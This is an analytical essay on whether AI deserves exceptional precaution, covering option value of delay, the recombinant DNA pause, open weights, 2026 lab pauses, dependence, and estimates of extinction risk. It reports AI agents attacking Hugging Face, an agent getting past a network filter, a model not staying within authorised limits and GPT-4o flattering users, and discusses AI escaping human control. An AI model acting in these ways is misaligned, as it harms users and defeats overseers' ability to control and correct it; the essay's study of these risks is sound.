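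Suppose a country is deciding whether to deploy a new AI system. In the first year the system will bring benefits worth 10. After that, there is a 90% chance that it proves safe and brings another 100, and a 10% chance that it proves harmful and causes a loss of 500. If the country waits a year, it gives up the first 10 but may find out whether the system is safe.

| Choice | Calculation | Average value |
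|---|---|---|
| Deploy now, with no way back | 10 + 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500 | 50 |
| Wait, learn whether it is safe, then decide | 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 0 | 90 |
| Deploy now and withdraw it if it proves harmful | 10 + 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 0 | 100 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then deploy | 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500 | 40 |

Irreversibility justifies delay only if the country would learn something by waiting. Deploying at once with no way back is worth 50 on average, which is better than never deploying, but waiting a year to learn first is worth 90, because the delay loses only 10 and avoids an average loss of 50. If the country would learn nothing by waiting, it should deploy at once, because the delay would lose 10 and leave the danger unchanged. It should also deploy at once if it can withdraw the system in time, since it would then gain 100.

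*Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) measures option value as the value of waiting with the chance to learn minus the value of waiting without it. Here that is 90 − 40 = 50. Officials who overlook the chance to learn will compare 50 for deploying now with 40 for waiting, and deploy. If they subtract the option value from the value of deploying, like a tax, they will compare 0 with 40 and wait.

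Waiting can be better than irreversible deployment even if the study might miss the harm. If a year of study has a chance *q* of exposing a harmful system, waiting is worth 40 + 50*q*, which beats irreversible deployment whenever *q* is above 20%. Withdrawal has to be much more reliable to justify deploying now instead of waiting for a certain answer. If it works with probability *r*, deploying now is worth 50 + 50*r*, which is the better choice only when *r* is above 80%. The calculation also assumes that the loss comes after the warning, because the right to withdraw the system at the end of the year would be worthless if it could do its 500 of damage in the first week.

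Option value is sometimes small in practice. The OECD cites research on tropical forests in Costa Rica which found that uncertainty justified conserving more forest, but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions about what the forest was worth. Arrow and Fisher thought irreversibility reduced the benefits of an action, and that people should then weigh the remaining benefits against the costs as usual, so an irreversible action could still be justified.

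### How people would learn

Whether delay brings knowledge depends on how people find out about a harm. Fisher and Hanemann distinguish learning that requires development from learning that doesn't. An oil company has to drill to find out whether there is oil under the seabed, but biologists can study a forest's medicinal plants without felling the forest. If people can learn only by developing, the case for some early development is stronger.

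Economists who have applied this reasoning to AI disagree about which kind of case it is. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) assume that society learns about the danger over time, regardless of how many industries have adopted the technology, and that some industries couldn't stop using it after a disaster. Under these assumptions, it is best to adopt AI slowly and speed up only when people are fairly sure that no disaster is coming. They also found that a faster-growing technology should sometimes be adopted more slowly, because the damage it could do grows with its abilities and a short delay sacrifices little compared with the large gains still to come.

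*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) assumes instead that harms come to light only when people use AI. Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, but there is a 40% chance that it also does damage of 3 in each. The first period is worth 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.2 on average. If full use in that period reveals whether AI is harmful, and the government can then withdraw it, the second period is worth 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 on average. The total is 0.4, so the government should go ahead even though it expects a loss at first. If it couldn't withdraw AI, it would have more reason to hold back, though Gans found that a limited first step could still be the best choice.

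Both assumptions seem right for some harms. A company can test whether a model gives out instructions for a nerve agent without releasing the model. But no laboratory could have shown how pupils would write after five years of homework with a chatbot, and Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that schools may be unable to stop using chatbots even if it becomes clear that they harm learning.

A government in that position can start with a pilot in some schools instead of choosing between all and none. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which deals with companies that adopt AI, describes a pilot as a third choice, in which the company pays a limited cost, learns how the technology works in its own organisation, and can still decide against it. It also cites earlier research showing that a decision made in stages keeps an option open only if the company can actually stop and its possible loss is limited.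 A one-year trial of a chatbot in twenty schools would meet both conditions. A small trial of a contagious virus would not, because it could start an epidemic.

### Delay can be irreversible too

Delaying or restricting AI can also cause harm that is hard or impossible to undo. If AI would help doctors find a cancer drug and a rule delays it by a year, lifting the rule later won't help the patients who died in that year. If a government licenses only three companies to build advanced AI, they might gain a lead in money and political influence that lasts long after the licences expire.

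Sunstein makes the same point about the environment. A country that burns less coal may build more nuclear plants, which carry their own lasting risks, and it can't recover the money it spends on them. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that drastic measures against superintelligent AI would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. They would then expect harms like those of earlier technologies, such as inequality.

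These losses belong in the same calculation as the others. In the example, a year's delay cost 10. If early deployment would save enough lives to be worth 60, then deploying now, even irreversibly, would be worth 100 and waiting only 90. The objection can therefore defeat the case for a particular delay, but not the general argument, because a country that waits can usually still deploy next year, while one that has deployed irreversibly can no longer choose to wait.

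That reply is weaker when the danger is a lasting concentration of power. Companies that profit from a licensing rule will defend it, so the rule may become as hard to remove as the technology in Collingridge's dilemma. Legislators can give a rule an expiry date and say in advance what evidence would lead them to repeal it sooner. Parson recommends controls that regulators can tighten or loosen as they learn. But legislators can renew an expiring rule, so people who worry about concentrated power have reason to prefer short delays and narrow rules.

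### The pause in genetic engineering

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, producing recombinant DNA. They usually grew it in *E. coli*, a bacterium that also lives in the human gut. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to modify *E. coli* with DNA from a monkey virus that caused tumours in hamsters, but he postponed the experiment after colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped. Nobody knew, and if the bacteria had spread from person to person, they could not have been retrieved.

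In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One kind would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would use DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer. The pause was voluntary, and as far as anyone knows, researchers kept to it.

In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California. They agreed that most recombinant DNA experiments could go ahead under precautions that matched the risk, but that nobody should do the most dangerous ones yet. The precautions included sealed laboratories and strains of *E. coli* too weak to survive outside the lab. The National Institutes of Health, which funded much American biology research, turned this approach into detailed guidelines in June 1976.

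Biologists then used the time to find out how dangerous the work was. In one experiment, they worked in a laboratory with the highest level of containment, where they put the DNA of a virus that causes tumours in mice into *E. coli* and gave the bacteria to mice. The bacteria were far less infectious than the virus itself. The institutes began to relax the guidelines in 1979, and by the early 1980s most experiments were exempt.

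The precautions made some research harder. In 1978 a Harvard team that wanted to grow the human insulin gene in bacteria had to take its work to a military laboratory in England, because the guidelines required stricter containment than it had at home. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, came to think the restrictions were a mistake. Half a century of such experiments hasn't caused the epidemic people feared, so the warning was probably a false alarm. But the pause was still sensible in 1974, because the possible harm was irreversible, a few months' delay did little damage when nobody yet had a product to sell, and the researchers had a way to learn about the risk.

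Parson's less comfortable reading is that experts knew so little at the time that their assessment may have been more of a ritual than a measurement, and the decision to go ahead may have been a lucky gamble. The mouse experiment is some evidence against this, because a bad result was possible and would have been a reason to keep the rules.

He thinks recombinant DNA was easy to control because the risk came from research. A few agencies controlled the funding, and the researchers were a small group who knew one another. AI developers have had products to sell and investors to satisfy for years, and when the Future of Life Institute asked them for a six-month pause in 2023, they carried on. The recombinant DNA case shows that a pause can work and later be lifted, but it is weak evidence that AI companies would agree to one.

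### Published models and hosted models

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who has them can run the model on their own computers indefinitely, without the developer's knowledge. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and about a week later somebody posted them on a public forum. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but it could not delete the copies people had already saved.

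Published weights therefore last and spread, the two properties that could have served as a warning about CFCs and PCBs. Developers usually train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone with the weights can retrain it to comply. Unlike a CFC molecule, a file of weights does nothing until somebody runs it. If a model can break into computers through a particular software flaw, engineers can repair the flaw, which makes the model less dangerous. If it can help someone make a biological virus, there may be no such repair. Publication can't be undone in either case, but only the second kind of harm is likely to last.

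A developer can run the model on its own servers for a year before deciding whether to publish the weights. Users would get many of the benefits during that year, and the developer would see what they did with the model. But waiting would delay the other benefits of publishing. Outside researchers can examine a published model much more thoroughly, and people who have their own copy don't depend on a company that could raise its prices or cut them off.

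A company that hosts a model can change it or switch it off. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days, after users noticed that it flattered them and praised bad ideas. Such a deployment comes close to the one worth 100 in the example, but falls short because the company can't recall the model's past output, such as code that customers have installed or advice they have followed. If someone steals the weights, the company can no longer fully withdraw the model either.

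### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both halted some of their own work in 2026. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the company began a two-week pause in the trial-and-error training that prepares its latest models for deployment, Axios reported in August. According to *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026), the company also held back its largest planned training run of this kind until 28 August. In September, after further incidents, OpenAI said it would pause all other training and testing of its most capable models and any use of them with tools, the Press Trust of India reported. The Wall Street Journal, cited by Reuters, then reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. Anthropic said in a 31 August post that it had halted external cybersecurity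 tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

These decisions are good evidence that a company can still stop a model that runs on its own machines, and that it will sometimes do so at a commercial cost. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI also said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. A delay for that purpose fits the option-value argument, provided the company learns how to build better safeguards. The August pause evidently wasn't enough, because OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August and an agent in a training run got past a network filter on 20 September.

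The pauses are much weaker evidence about the cases that worry people most. They came after agents had caused trouble, and they didn't undo the attack on Hugging Face. The companies chose to pause, so nobody learned whether a government could have forced an unwilling company to stop, or how long a company would stay paused while a rival caught up. Semafor reported that in February 2026 Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Shelving a model that the public has never used is also easier than withdrawing one that hospitals and banks rely on.

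### Dependence and loss of control

Users' attachment to a hosted model can make it hard for a company to withdraw it. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, so many users complained that the company restored the old model for paying customers within days. GPT-4o was then little more than a year old. An organisation that stopped using AI would also have to retrain staff and restore the systems that AI had replaced.

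The history of electricity suggests how deep such dependence could become. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that factories gained little from electric power for nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central generating station. The gains came when owners redesigned whole factories around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. By then, returning to steam would have meant rebuilding the factory again. If AI spreads as slowly as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, people will have years to notice a problem, but reversing it will become harder each year.

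Organisations can pay to keep the skills they would need to stop using a technology. Airlines have pilots practise flying by hand, although the autopilot does most of the flying. A hospital that uses AI to read scans could likewise have its radiologists read some scans unaided. This costs money every year and looks wasteful as long as nothing goes wrong, and competition makes it tempting to cut the expense. One hospital might be able to reverse that decision, but if every hospital made it, after twenty years there might be nobody left to train new radiologists.

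Some people who warn about AI fear a more complete kind of irreversibility, in which an AI system becomes able to stop people from correcting it or switching it off. People would then lose control of that system, and perhaps of most other important decisions too. This loss would be permanent almost by definition, but its permanence is not evidence that it will happen. Critics doubt that any system could gain this ability. Companies can pause today's models, but that is weak evidence about whether they could pause a much more capable one.

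This danger also changes the argument about learning. Gans was mainly discussing harms such as misinformation and lost jobs, which a society can suffer for a while and then reduce. People couldn't correct a permanent loss of control afterwards, so they would have to learn about it beforehand, from weaker models or in sealed conditions, as the biologists did with weakened bacteria and mice. The biologists could trust the mouse experiment because a mouse's gut is reasonably like a human one. It is much less clear that a model that can't escape human control behaves like one that can. A delay used for such tests could be very useful if it does, but otherwise researchers could finish the tests knowing little more about the danger than when they began.

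## Scale: how bad the worst outcome could be

An irreversible mistake can still be small. Cutting down an oak is permanent, for example, but it doesn't endanger the town. People who call AI exceptional usually fear a mistake that is both permanent and enormous, perhaps one that kills everyone. To judge that fear, it helps to know what "enormous" can mean and how anyone could rule out the worst outcome in advance.

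### Reach, accident size and shared failures

The scale of a technology can mean how many people it affects, how much harm one accident can do, or how likely its failures are to happen together. Billions of people use cars, and crashes kill more than a million people a year, but a single crash usually kills at most a few. A large dam serves far fewer people, yet tens of thousands drowned when the Banqiao dam and others in central China burst during a typhoon in 1975.

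Shared failures can make the worst outcome worse even when the average number of failures stays the same. If a thousand hospitals each run their own scheduling software, and each has a 1% chance of a crash this year, about ten will have a crash and the others can take their patients. If all thousand run the same program with the same fault, there is a 1% chance that the software crashes at all of them at once. The average is still ten crashes, but in the bad case no other hospital can take the patients.

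A single flaw can do widespread damage when many systems share it. In 1970, most American corn shared a trait that made it vulnerable to one strain of corn blight, which destroyed about 15% of the crop. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded flights around the world.

Hundreds of millions of people already use chatbots. AI systems are also prone to shared failures, because a few companies supply most of the leading models and every copy of a model has the same weaknesses. AI agents can act together too. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). But none of this shows how much harm one AI accident could do, because an error can reach a billion people and still do very little damage if it is as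 minor as a bad recipe.

### Why a calm record can mislead

Statisticians call disaster losses heavy-tailed, which means that extreme events are rare but so large that one can exceed all the earlier ones combined. Height is not heavy-tailed, so the tallest person in a group of a thousand adults adds almost nothing to the total. Before 2020, the two dangerous new coronaviruses of this century, SARS and MERS, had killed fewer than 2,000 people between them. Covid-19 then killed 7 million, by the count James Lewis uses in *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, a commentary for the Washington think tank CSIS.

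Lewis, who thinks fears of AI are baseless, cites the 7 million deaths from COVID-19 as evidence of exaggeration, because a pundit had said in 2019 that the next pandemic would kill "tens of millions". But that count includes only confirmed deaths. The World Health Organization estimated about 15 million more deaths than normal in 2020 and 2021 alone. The pundit's prediction was much closer than an extrapolation from SARS would have been.

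The wars, famines and epidemics that Steinhardt counted in *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* have a heavy tail too. His figures imply that the yearly chance of a disaster killing at least a share *r* of humanity is about 0.0002/*r*, a pattern known as Zipf's law. Under this rule, disasters that kill between 10% and 100% of humanity happen a tenth as often as those that kill between 1% and 10%, but cause as many deaths in the long run. A disaster that breaks the record has a one in ten chance of being at least ten times as bad as the previous worst.

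A short record can therefore show little harm even when the long-run average is very high. If a technology kills ten people in an ordinary year and ten million in one year out of 200 on average, there is a 78% chance that fifty years will pass without the bad one. The recorded average would then be ten deaths a year, while the true average is about 50,000.

A heavy tail doesn't prove that the worst imaginable event is possible. Extending Steinhardt's rule to the whole of humanity gives a 0.02% chance of extinction each year, or one extinction every 5,000 years. *Homo sapiens* has lasted about 200,000 years, so the rule must break down before it reaches 100% of humanity. Disasters that kill 0.1% of humanity are also less than half as common as it predicts. Statistics can show that a record is too short to be reassuring, but to find out whether a technology could kill everyone, people have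 to examine how it would do so.

### The accepted exception

Many people who dismiss fears of AI accept that nuclear weapons are exceptional. Lewis calls talk of an existential threat from AI "nonsense with no basis in fact", but describes nuclear weapons as the only technology ever built that could cause an existential catastrophe.

A single nuclear weapon could destroy far more than any earlier weapon. In March 1945, about 280 American bombers burned much of Tokyo and killed about 100,000 people. Five months later, a single bomb did comparable damage to Hiroshima, and by 1954 the United States had tested one about a thousand times as powerful. Governments then put such weapons on missiles that could reach their targets in under forty minutes. Lewis writes that a war fought with thousands of these weapons would have killed hundreds of millions of people and destroyed entire economies.

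In 1933, Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, dismissed talk of atomic power as "moonshine". Soon afterwards, in London, the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard realised that if one neutron could split an atom and release two more, the number of split atoms could double at every step. Eighty doublings would split about half a kilogram of uranium, the element that later proved suitable. Szilard patented the idea and assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. Chemists in Berlin split uranium in December 1938, and within months Szilard and Walter Zinn had detected the extra neutrons in New York. In the summer of 1939, Szilard helped write the letter in which Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that extremely powerful bombs might be possible.

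Szilard's warning depended on how many new neutrons a uranium atom releases on average when it splits, which other laboratories could measure. If the average had been less than one, no chain reaction could have started.

After the war, governments created institutions for this one technology. A 1946 law gave an American commission control of the country's fissile material and made information about nuclear weapons secret by default. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, inspects nuclear sites. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most countries have promised never to acquire nuclear weapons. Nine countries have them today, fewer than the fifteen or more that President Kennedy feared might have them in the 1970s.

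These institutions came after two cities had been destroyed, and inspectors have an easier job because bomb material is hard to make. But governments did not wait for proof that a nuclear war would kill everyone. Even the war Lewis describes would leave billions of survivors, so a technology can justify exceptional treatment without threatening extinction.

### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

During World War II, physicists working on the atomic bomb considered one way it might kill everyone. Air is mostly nitrogen, and nitrogen nuclei release energy when they fuse. If the bomb made the air around it hot enough, fusion there might heat the next layer of air, and the reaction might spread around the world.

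Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller set out the case against a nuclear bomb igniting the atmosphere in a secret report of 1946, a year after the first test. The reaction could sustain itself only if fusion added energy to hot air faster than electrons radiated it away, so they compared the two rates. Where they didn't know a quantity, they chose a value that made ignition more likely, for instance by assuming that nitrogen nuclei react whenever they touch.

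Even under these assumptions, they wrote in their summary, "the energy losses to radiation always overcompensate the gains" (reproduced in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*). The margin shrank as the air got hotter, and at the highest temperatures losses were only about 1.6 times gains. But heating enough air to such a temperature would have required the complete fission of more than a thousand tonnes of bomb material, while the Hiroshima bomb fissioned about one kilogram.

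The three physicists still asked for further work, because their argument was complicated and had little experimental support. The physicist Kent (2003) points out in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* that they gave no probability of disaster. Yet Arthur Compton, a leader of the bomb project, reportedly told an interviewer that he would have stopped the test if the chance of catastrophe had been above three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. Kent asked Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, about the figure through an intermediary. Bethe suggested that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head", and thought it far too large, since no bomb could plausibly create the necessary conditions.

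In 1979 two American physicists, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, found that a nuclear bomb could ignite the oceans if seawater contained twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and the bomb had a yield of 20 million megatons. Stating these conditions is more convincing than giving a small probability, because anyone can see how far the real world is from meeting them.

### The collider and the cosmic rays

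The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), at the CERN laboratory near Geneva, smashes protons together at very high energy. Before it started, some people feared it would create a tiny black hole that would swallow the Earth, or a "strangelet", a hypothetical lump of matter that might convert everything it touched into more of the same matter.

*Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) bases its safety argument mainly on cosmic rays, fast particles that constantly arrive from space. The LHC was expected to produce about 10^17 collisions in each of its two main detectors. Since the Earth formed, more than 3 × 10^22 cosmic rays have hit it with at least the equivalent energy. Cosmic rays have therefore repeated the whole LHC experiment about 100,000 times on Earth, and about a billion times on the Sun, without destroying either.

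The comparison isn't exact, because a cosmic ray hits a particle that is nearly at rest, so whatever they create keeps moving fast and could pass straight through the Earth. In the LHC, two beams meet head on, so the products can be slow enough to stay in the Earth. Ellis and colleagues dealt with this difference in stages. According to standard theory, any tiny black hole would evaporate almost at once. If it didn't, it would probably carry an electric charge, in which case the Earth and the Sun would already have stopped billions like it, with no visible effect. If black holes could be both stable and neutral, very dense stars such as white dwarfs would have stopped them, yet those stars still exist.

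*The Black Hole Case* (2009) describes how CERN's safety argument changed. Its 2003 review relied on black hole evaporation, which was widely accepted but which no one had directly observed. The 2008 review relied mostly on cosmic rays, and CERN's policy committee then called the result "proof" of safety. The newer argument is better, but the change suggests that the 2003 reviewers were more confident than their argument justified.

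An American review made a clearer mistake. Before another collider opened at Brookhaven, near New York, physicists used the Moon's survival to calculate upper limits on the risk of destroying the Earth. One limit was about 1 in 10,000, which they said left "a comfortable margin of error". They withdrew such reassurances after Kent objected. Because these were upper limits, the true risk could have been zero, but even their revised cautious limit of 1 in 100,000 guaranteed only that expected deaths were below 60,000. Kent calculated that matching existing policy on radiation hazards would require a limit of about 10^−15 a year.

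### When the safety argument is wrong

Even a careful safety argument can contain a mistake that nobody has noticed. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, showed how to allow for this. If X means that the catastrophe happens and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A).

Here P(X|A) is the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound, which is the figure a safety report provides. Suppose that figure is one in a billion. Suppose also that the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and that the catastrophe would have a one in a thousand chance of happening if it is. Then

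P(X) = 10^−9 × 0.999 + 10^−3 × 10^−3 ≈ 10^−6.

The total is about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure of one in a billion, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. A smaller figure in the report would barely change the total. Michelangelo Mangano, one of the LHC's reviewers, once spoke of a probability below 10^−40, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). Using that figure instead would still give a total of about one in a million.

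Many arguments have more than a one in a thousand chance of being flawed. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. They distinguish errors of theory, model and calculation. Lord Kelvin had the wrong theory when he estimated the Earth's age at 20 to 40 million years, because nobody yet knew about radioactive heating. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 to a calculation error, because one program used imperial units and another expected metric.

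The 1954 hydrogen bomb test Castle Bravo is an example of a prediction based on a faulty model. Its designers at Los Alamos predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the actual yield was 15 because they had ignored the contribution of one form of lithium. Fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. The same laboratory had correctly predicted that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere, and its physicists believed they understood the nuclear reactions involved in both cases.

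The most doubtful number in the formula is P(X|not A), the risk if the argument fails, which Ord and colleagues admit is very hard to estimate. In effect, it is the estimate people would have made without the argument. A flaw in the argument also doesn't necessarily mean the risk is high. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found that the Brookhaven review had overlooked survivor bias, but after correcting for it they still put the risk below one in a trillion a year. So the formula gives a good reason to distrust an estimate of one in a billion, but it doesn't show that one in a million is right.

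This reasoning doesn't rule out harmless acts such as dropping a pencil. Nobody can prove that dropping it won't destroy the world, but the same is true of holding on to it, and with no plausible mechanism for either, the two doubts cancel out. Doubt about a conclusion can also be reduced by finding a second, independent argument for it. If each argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. The safety case for the LHC is stronger because it uses more than one argument, although a mistaken theory could still undermine several of its stages at once.

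### Does AI have a comparable argument?

Nobody has a similar argument ruling out catastrophe from AI systems far more capable than people. Physicists could use cosmic rays to argue that particle colliders were safe because similar collisions already happen in nature. The nearest natural precedent for such AI is the spread of humans among other animals, which helped drive mammoths to extinction. The calculation showing that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere used known laws to compare energy gains with energy losses, but no known law sets a similar limit on what a very capable AI system could do.

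Some narrower safety arguments for AI exist. If thorough tests show that a model can't help anyone make a dangerous virus, the model is safe in that respect. But the argument doesn't cover the next model, and it fails if the testers missed something the model could do. Like the physicists who did the atmosphere calculation, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a process will lose force faster than it gains it, in their case because limits outside an AI system will hold it back. The physicists could put pessimistic numbers on both the gain and the loss, but nobody has done that for the power of a superintelligent system and the institutions that are supposed to restrain it.

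Tegmark wants AI companies to calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that people will lose control of superintelligence. PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests* reports that his own calculations put the threat at 90%. If Bethe was right about Compton's figure, the name is also a reminder that such figures can be wrong. Publishing the calculations would at least let other people criticise the companies' assumptions, but the results would be no more reliable than the guesses behind them.

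Very high estimates also need correcting for possible flaws in the arguments behind them. A reader might think that the argument in Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, if sound, makes extinction 99% likely. If she gives it an even chance of being sound and would otherwise put the risk at 5%, her overall estimate is 52%, which is still alarming but far from certainty.

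### How everyone could die

Hinton told the BBC in September 2026 that AI could design "very nasty viruses", carry out devastating cyberattacks or cause chaos "just by talking to people". International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* quotes him as adding that there were countless other ways. An AI system might do such things because someone ordered it to, or because people were in the way of its goal.

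A disaster that destroyed civilisation would not necessarily kill everyone. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that a further mechanism would have to reach the survivors to kill everyone, because people are widely dispersed and vary greatly in how much they depend on modern infrastructure. A cyberattack that shut down every power station could cause mass starvation, but it would not by itself kill a family that grows its own food on a remote island.

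A virus could reach the island if someone carried it there. But a disease that kills most of its hosts usually runs out of people to infect. In his review of extinct species, Steinhardt cites research on the exceptions, which tend to be pathogens that stay infectious for a long time or can also live in another species. A designer could try to give a virus those properties, or release several viruses at once. It is much less clear whether anyone could make this work against people who knew about the danger and isolated themselves.

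Habitat destruction is a slower route and, according to research Steinhardt cites, the main cause of extinctions today. People seldom clear a forest to kill its beetles, but the beetles die anyway. Similarly, an economy run by AI might cover so much land with factories and power plants that people could no longer grow food, even on remote islands. This could reach everyone, but only if people had already lost control of the economy and couldn't get it back. Anyone who relies on this scenario has to explain how they would lose control permanently.

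The philosopher David Thorstad, who has written a long series of blog posts about exaggerated risks, thinks that people who give high estimates of extinction risk owe readers a detailed account of how extinction would happen, and that they often fail to provide one. His demand is reasonable, since a mechanism that others could check was one of the things that distinguished the warning about CFCs from the warnings about railway madness. Lewis instead assumes the warnings are wrong and asks only why people give them.

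People often reply to criticism like Thorstad's that a beginner can expect to lose to a chess champion without knowing which moves will beat her. But the beginner knows this because champions have beaten many beginners, and nobody has watched a superintelligent system compete with humanity.

Steinhardt points out that most stories about the future are too specific to be probable, so each scenario may look far-fetched even when the total risk is substantial. Twenty independent routes to the worst outcome, each with a 0.5% chance, would together give it a chance of nearly 10%. However, someone still has to justify the 0.5%, and the routes are not independent if they all require an AI system to escape human control.

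### What experts estimate

The best-known estimates come from surveys by the research group AI Impacts. In 2023 it asked AI researchers for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The group repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. The median rose to 10% and the mean to 18.3%, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio.

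| Who answered | Outcome | Median estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| Experts in the same tournament | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 3% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment | 5% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or severe disempowerment | 10% |
| 59 people invited to a summit on existential risk, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 | 25% |
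| Audience at a Harvard event on AI risk, before it began | Extinction or severe disempowerment | 40–60% |

The last two groups chose to attend events about the danger, so their high figures are unsurprising. The researchers are a broader group, but only about 10% of those invited in 2024 replied, and people at the leading AI companies were probably under-represented. Answers also depend heavily on how the question is worded. The researchers gave a median date of 2042 for a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2098 for the same chance that every occupation could be automated.

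Individual estimates also varied widely around the medians. In the 2022 tournament, the middle 90% of estimates above zero ran from about one in a million to 37%. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that answers in the 2023 survey ranged from 0% to 100%. Its main experiment put the survey's question to 241 language models. Their median answer was 10%, and nine in ten answered between 3.5% and 15.8%. This only weakly confirms the human estimates, because the models probably learned from many of the same texts, including articles about the surveys.

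Public statements by individual researchers are even harder to compare. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic said in September 2026 that the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade was above 10%. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Klainerman (2026) lists two higher estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50% but gave no timeframe. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano as seeing a "meaningful risk" of losing control irreversibly in the very near term, a phrase that could mean 1% or 40%.

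Other alarming percentages concern much smaller disasters. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10% likely to have catastrophic results by 2030 if business continued as usual. But "catastrophic" there could mean a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion. Losing $100 billion would be serious, but humanity has survived many larger losses.

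Hinton called a 10% chance of extinction within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate", but also said that nobody knows how to estimate it. His caveat seems to apply to all these figures, because nobody can test them against a record of similar events. A person with no idea may choose 10% because it is a round number. Still, the surveys do show that very few informed people dismiss the risk as physicists dismissed the risk from the LHC. Even the superforecasters' 0.38% is nearly 4,000 times one in a million.

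### What a missing proof implies

The lack of a safety proof for AI is almost no evidence that AI is dangerous. Early aeroplanes and antibiotics had no proof that they could not end civilisation either, and they did not end it. We would expect such a proof to be missing whether advanced AI was dangerous or harmless, so its absence has a likelihood ratio close to 1. By contrast, OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably stay within its authorised limits is evidence about that model, because a well-behaved model would probably have passed the test.

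Without a safety argument, however, a tiny estimate of the risk is unjustified. The formula then reduces to P(X|not A), the estimate people would have made without the argument. For AI, that estimate has to come from past cases, proposed mechanisms and judgment, which are too rough to support a figure like one in a billion. A sceptic can reasonably argue for 0.1% on these grounds, and a worried person can argue for 10%. Someone who says the risk is below one in a million needs an argument more like the physicists'.

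This is a higher standard than scientists normally use. In an earlier paper, *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, Kent observes that researchers often ignore a hypothesis with a 1% chance of being right. That is sensible when they are deciding what to study next, but he argues that even a one in a million chance of error is alarmingly high when they are trying to rule out a global catastrophe.

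*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) draws a similar lesson from the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after engineers had warned against the launch. The engineers had no large statistical trials to support them either, but the possible loss was great enough that their concerns deserved serious consideration. It is harder to say how much enormous stakes should count when the probability is tiny, but few estimates of AI risk are that low.

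The people who would bear the risk also have a claim to be consulted. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising bridge, which would save five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. Most passengers would refuse. Advanced AI could bring far larger benefits, so the comparison doesn't show that people should refuse it, but developers should at least ask them before taking the risk.

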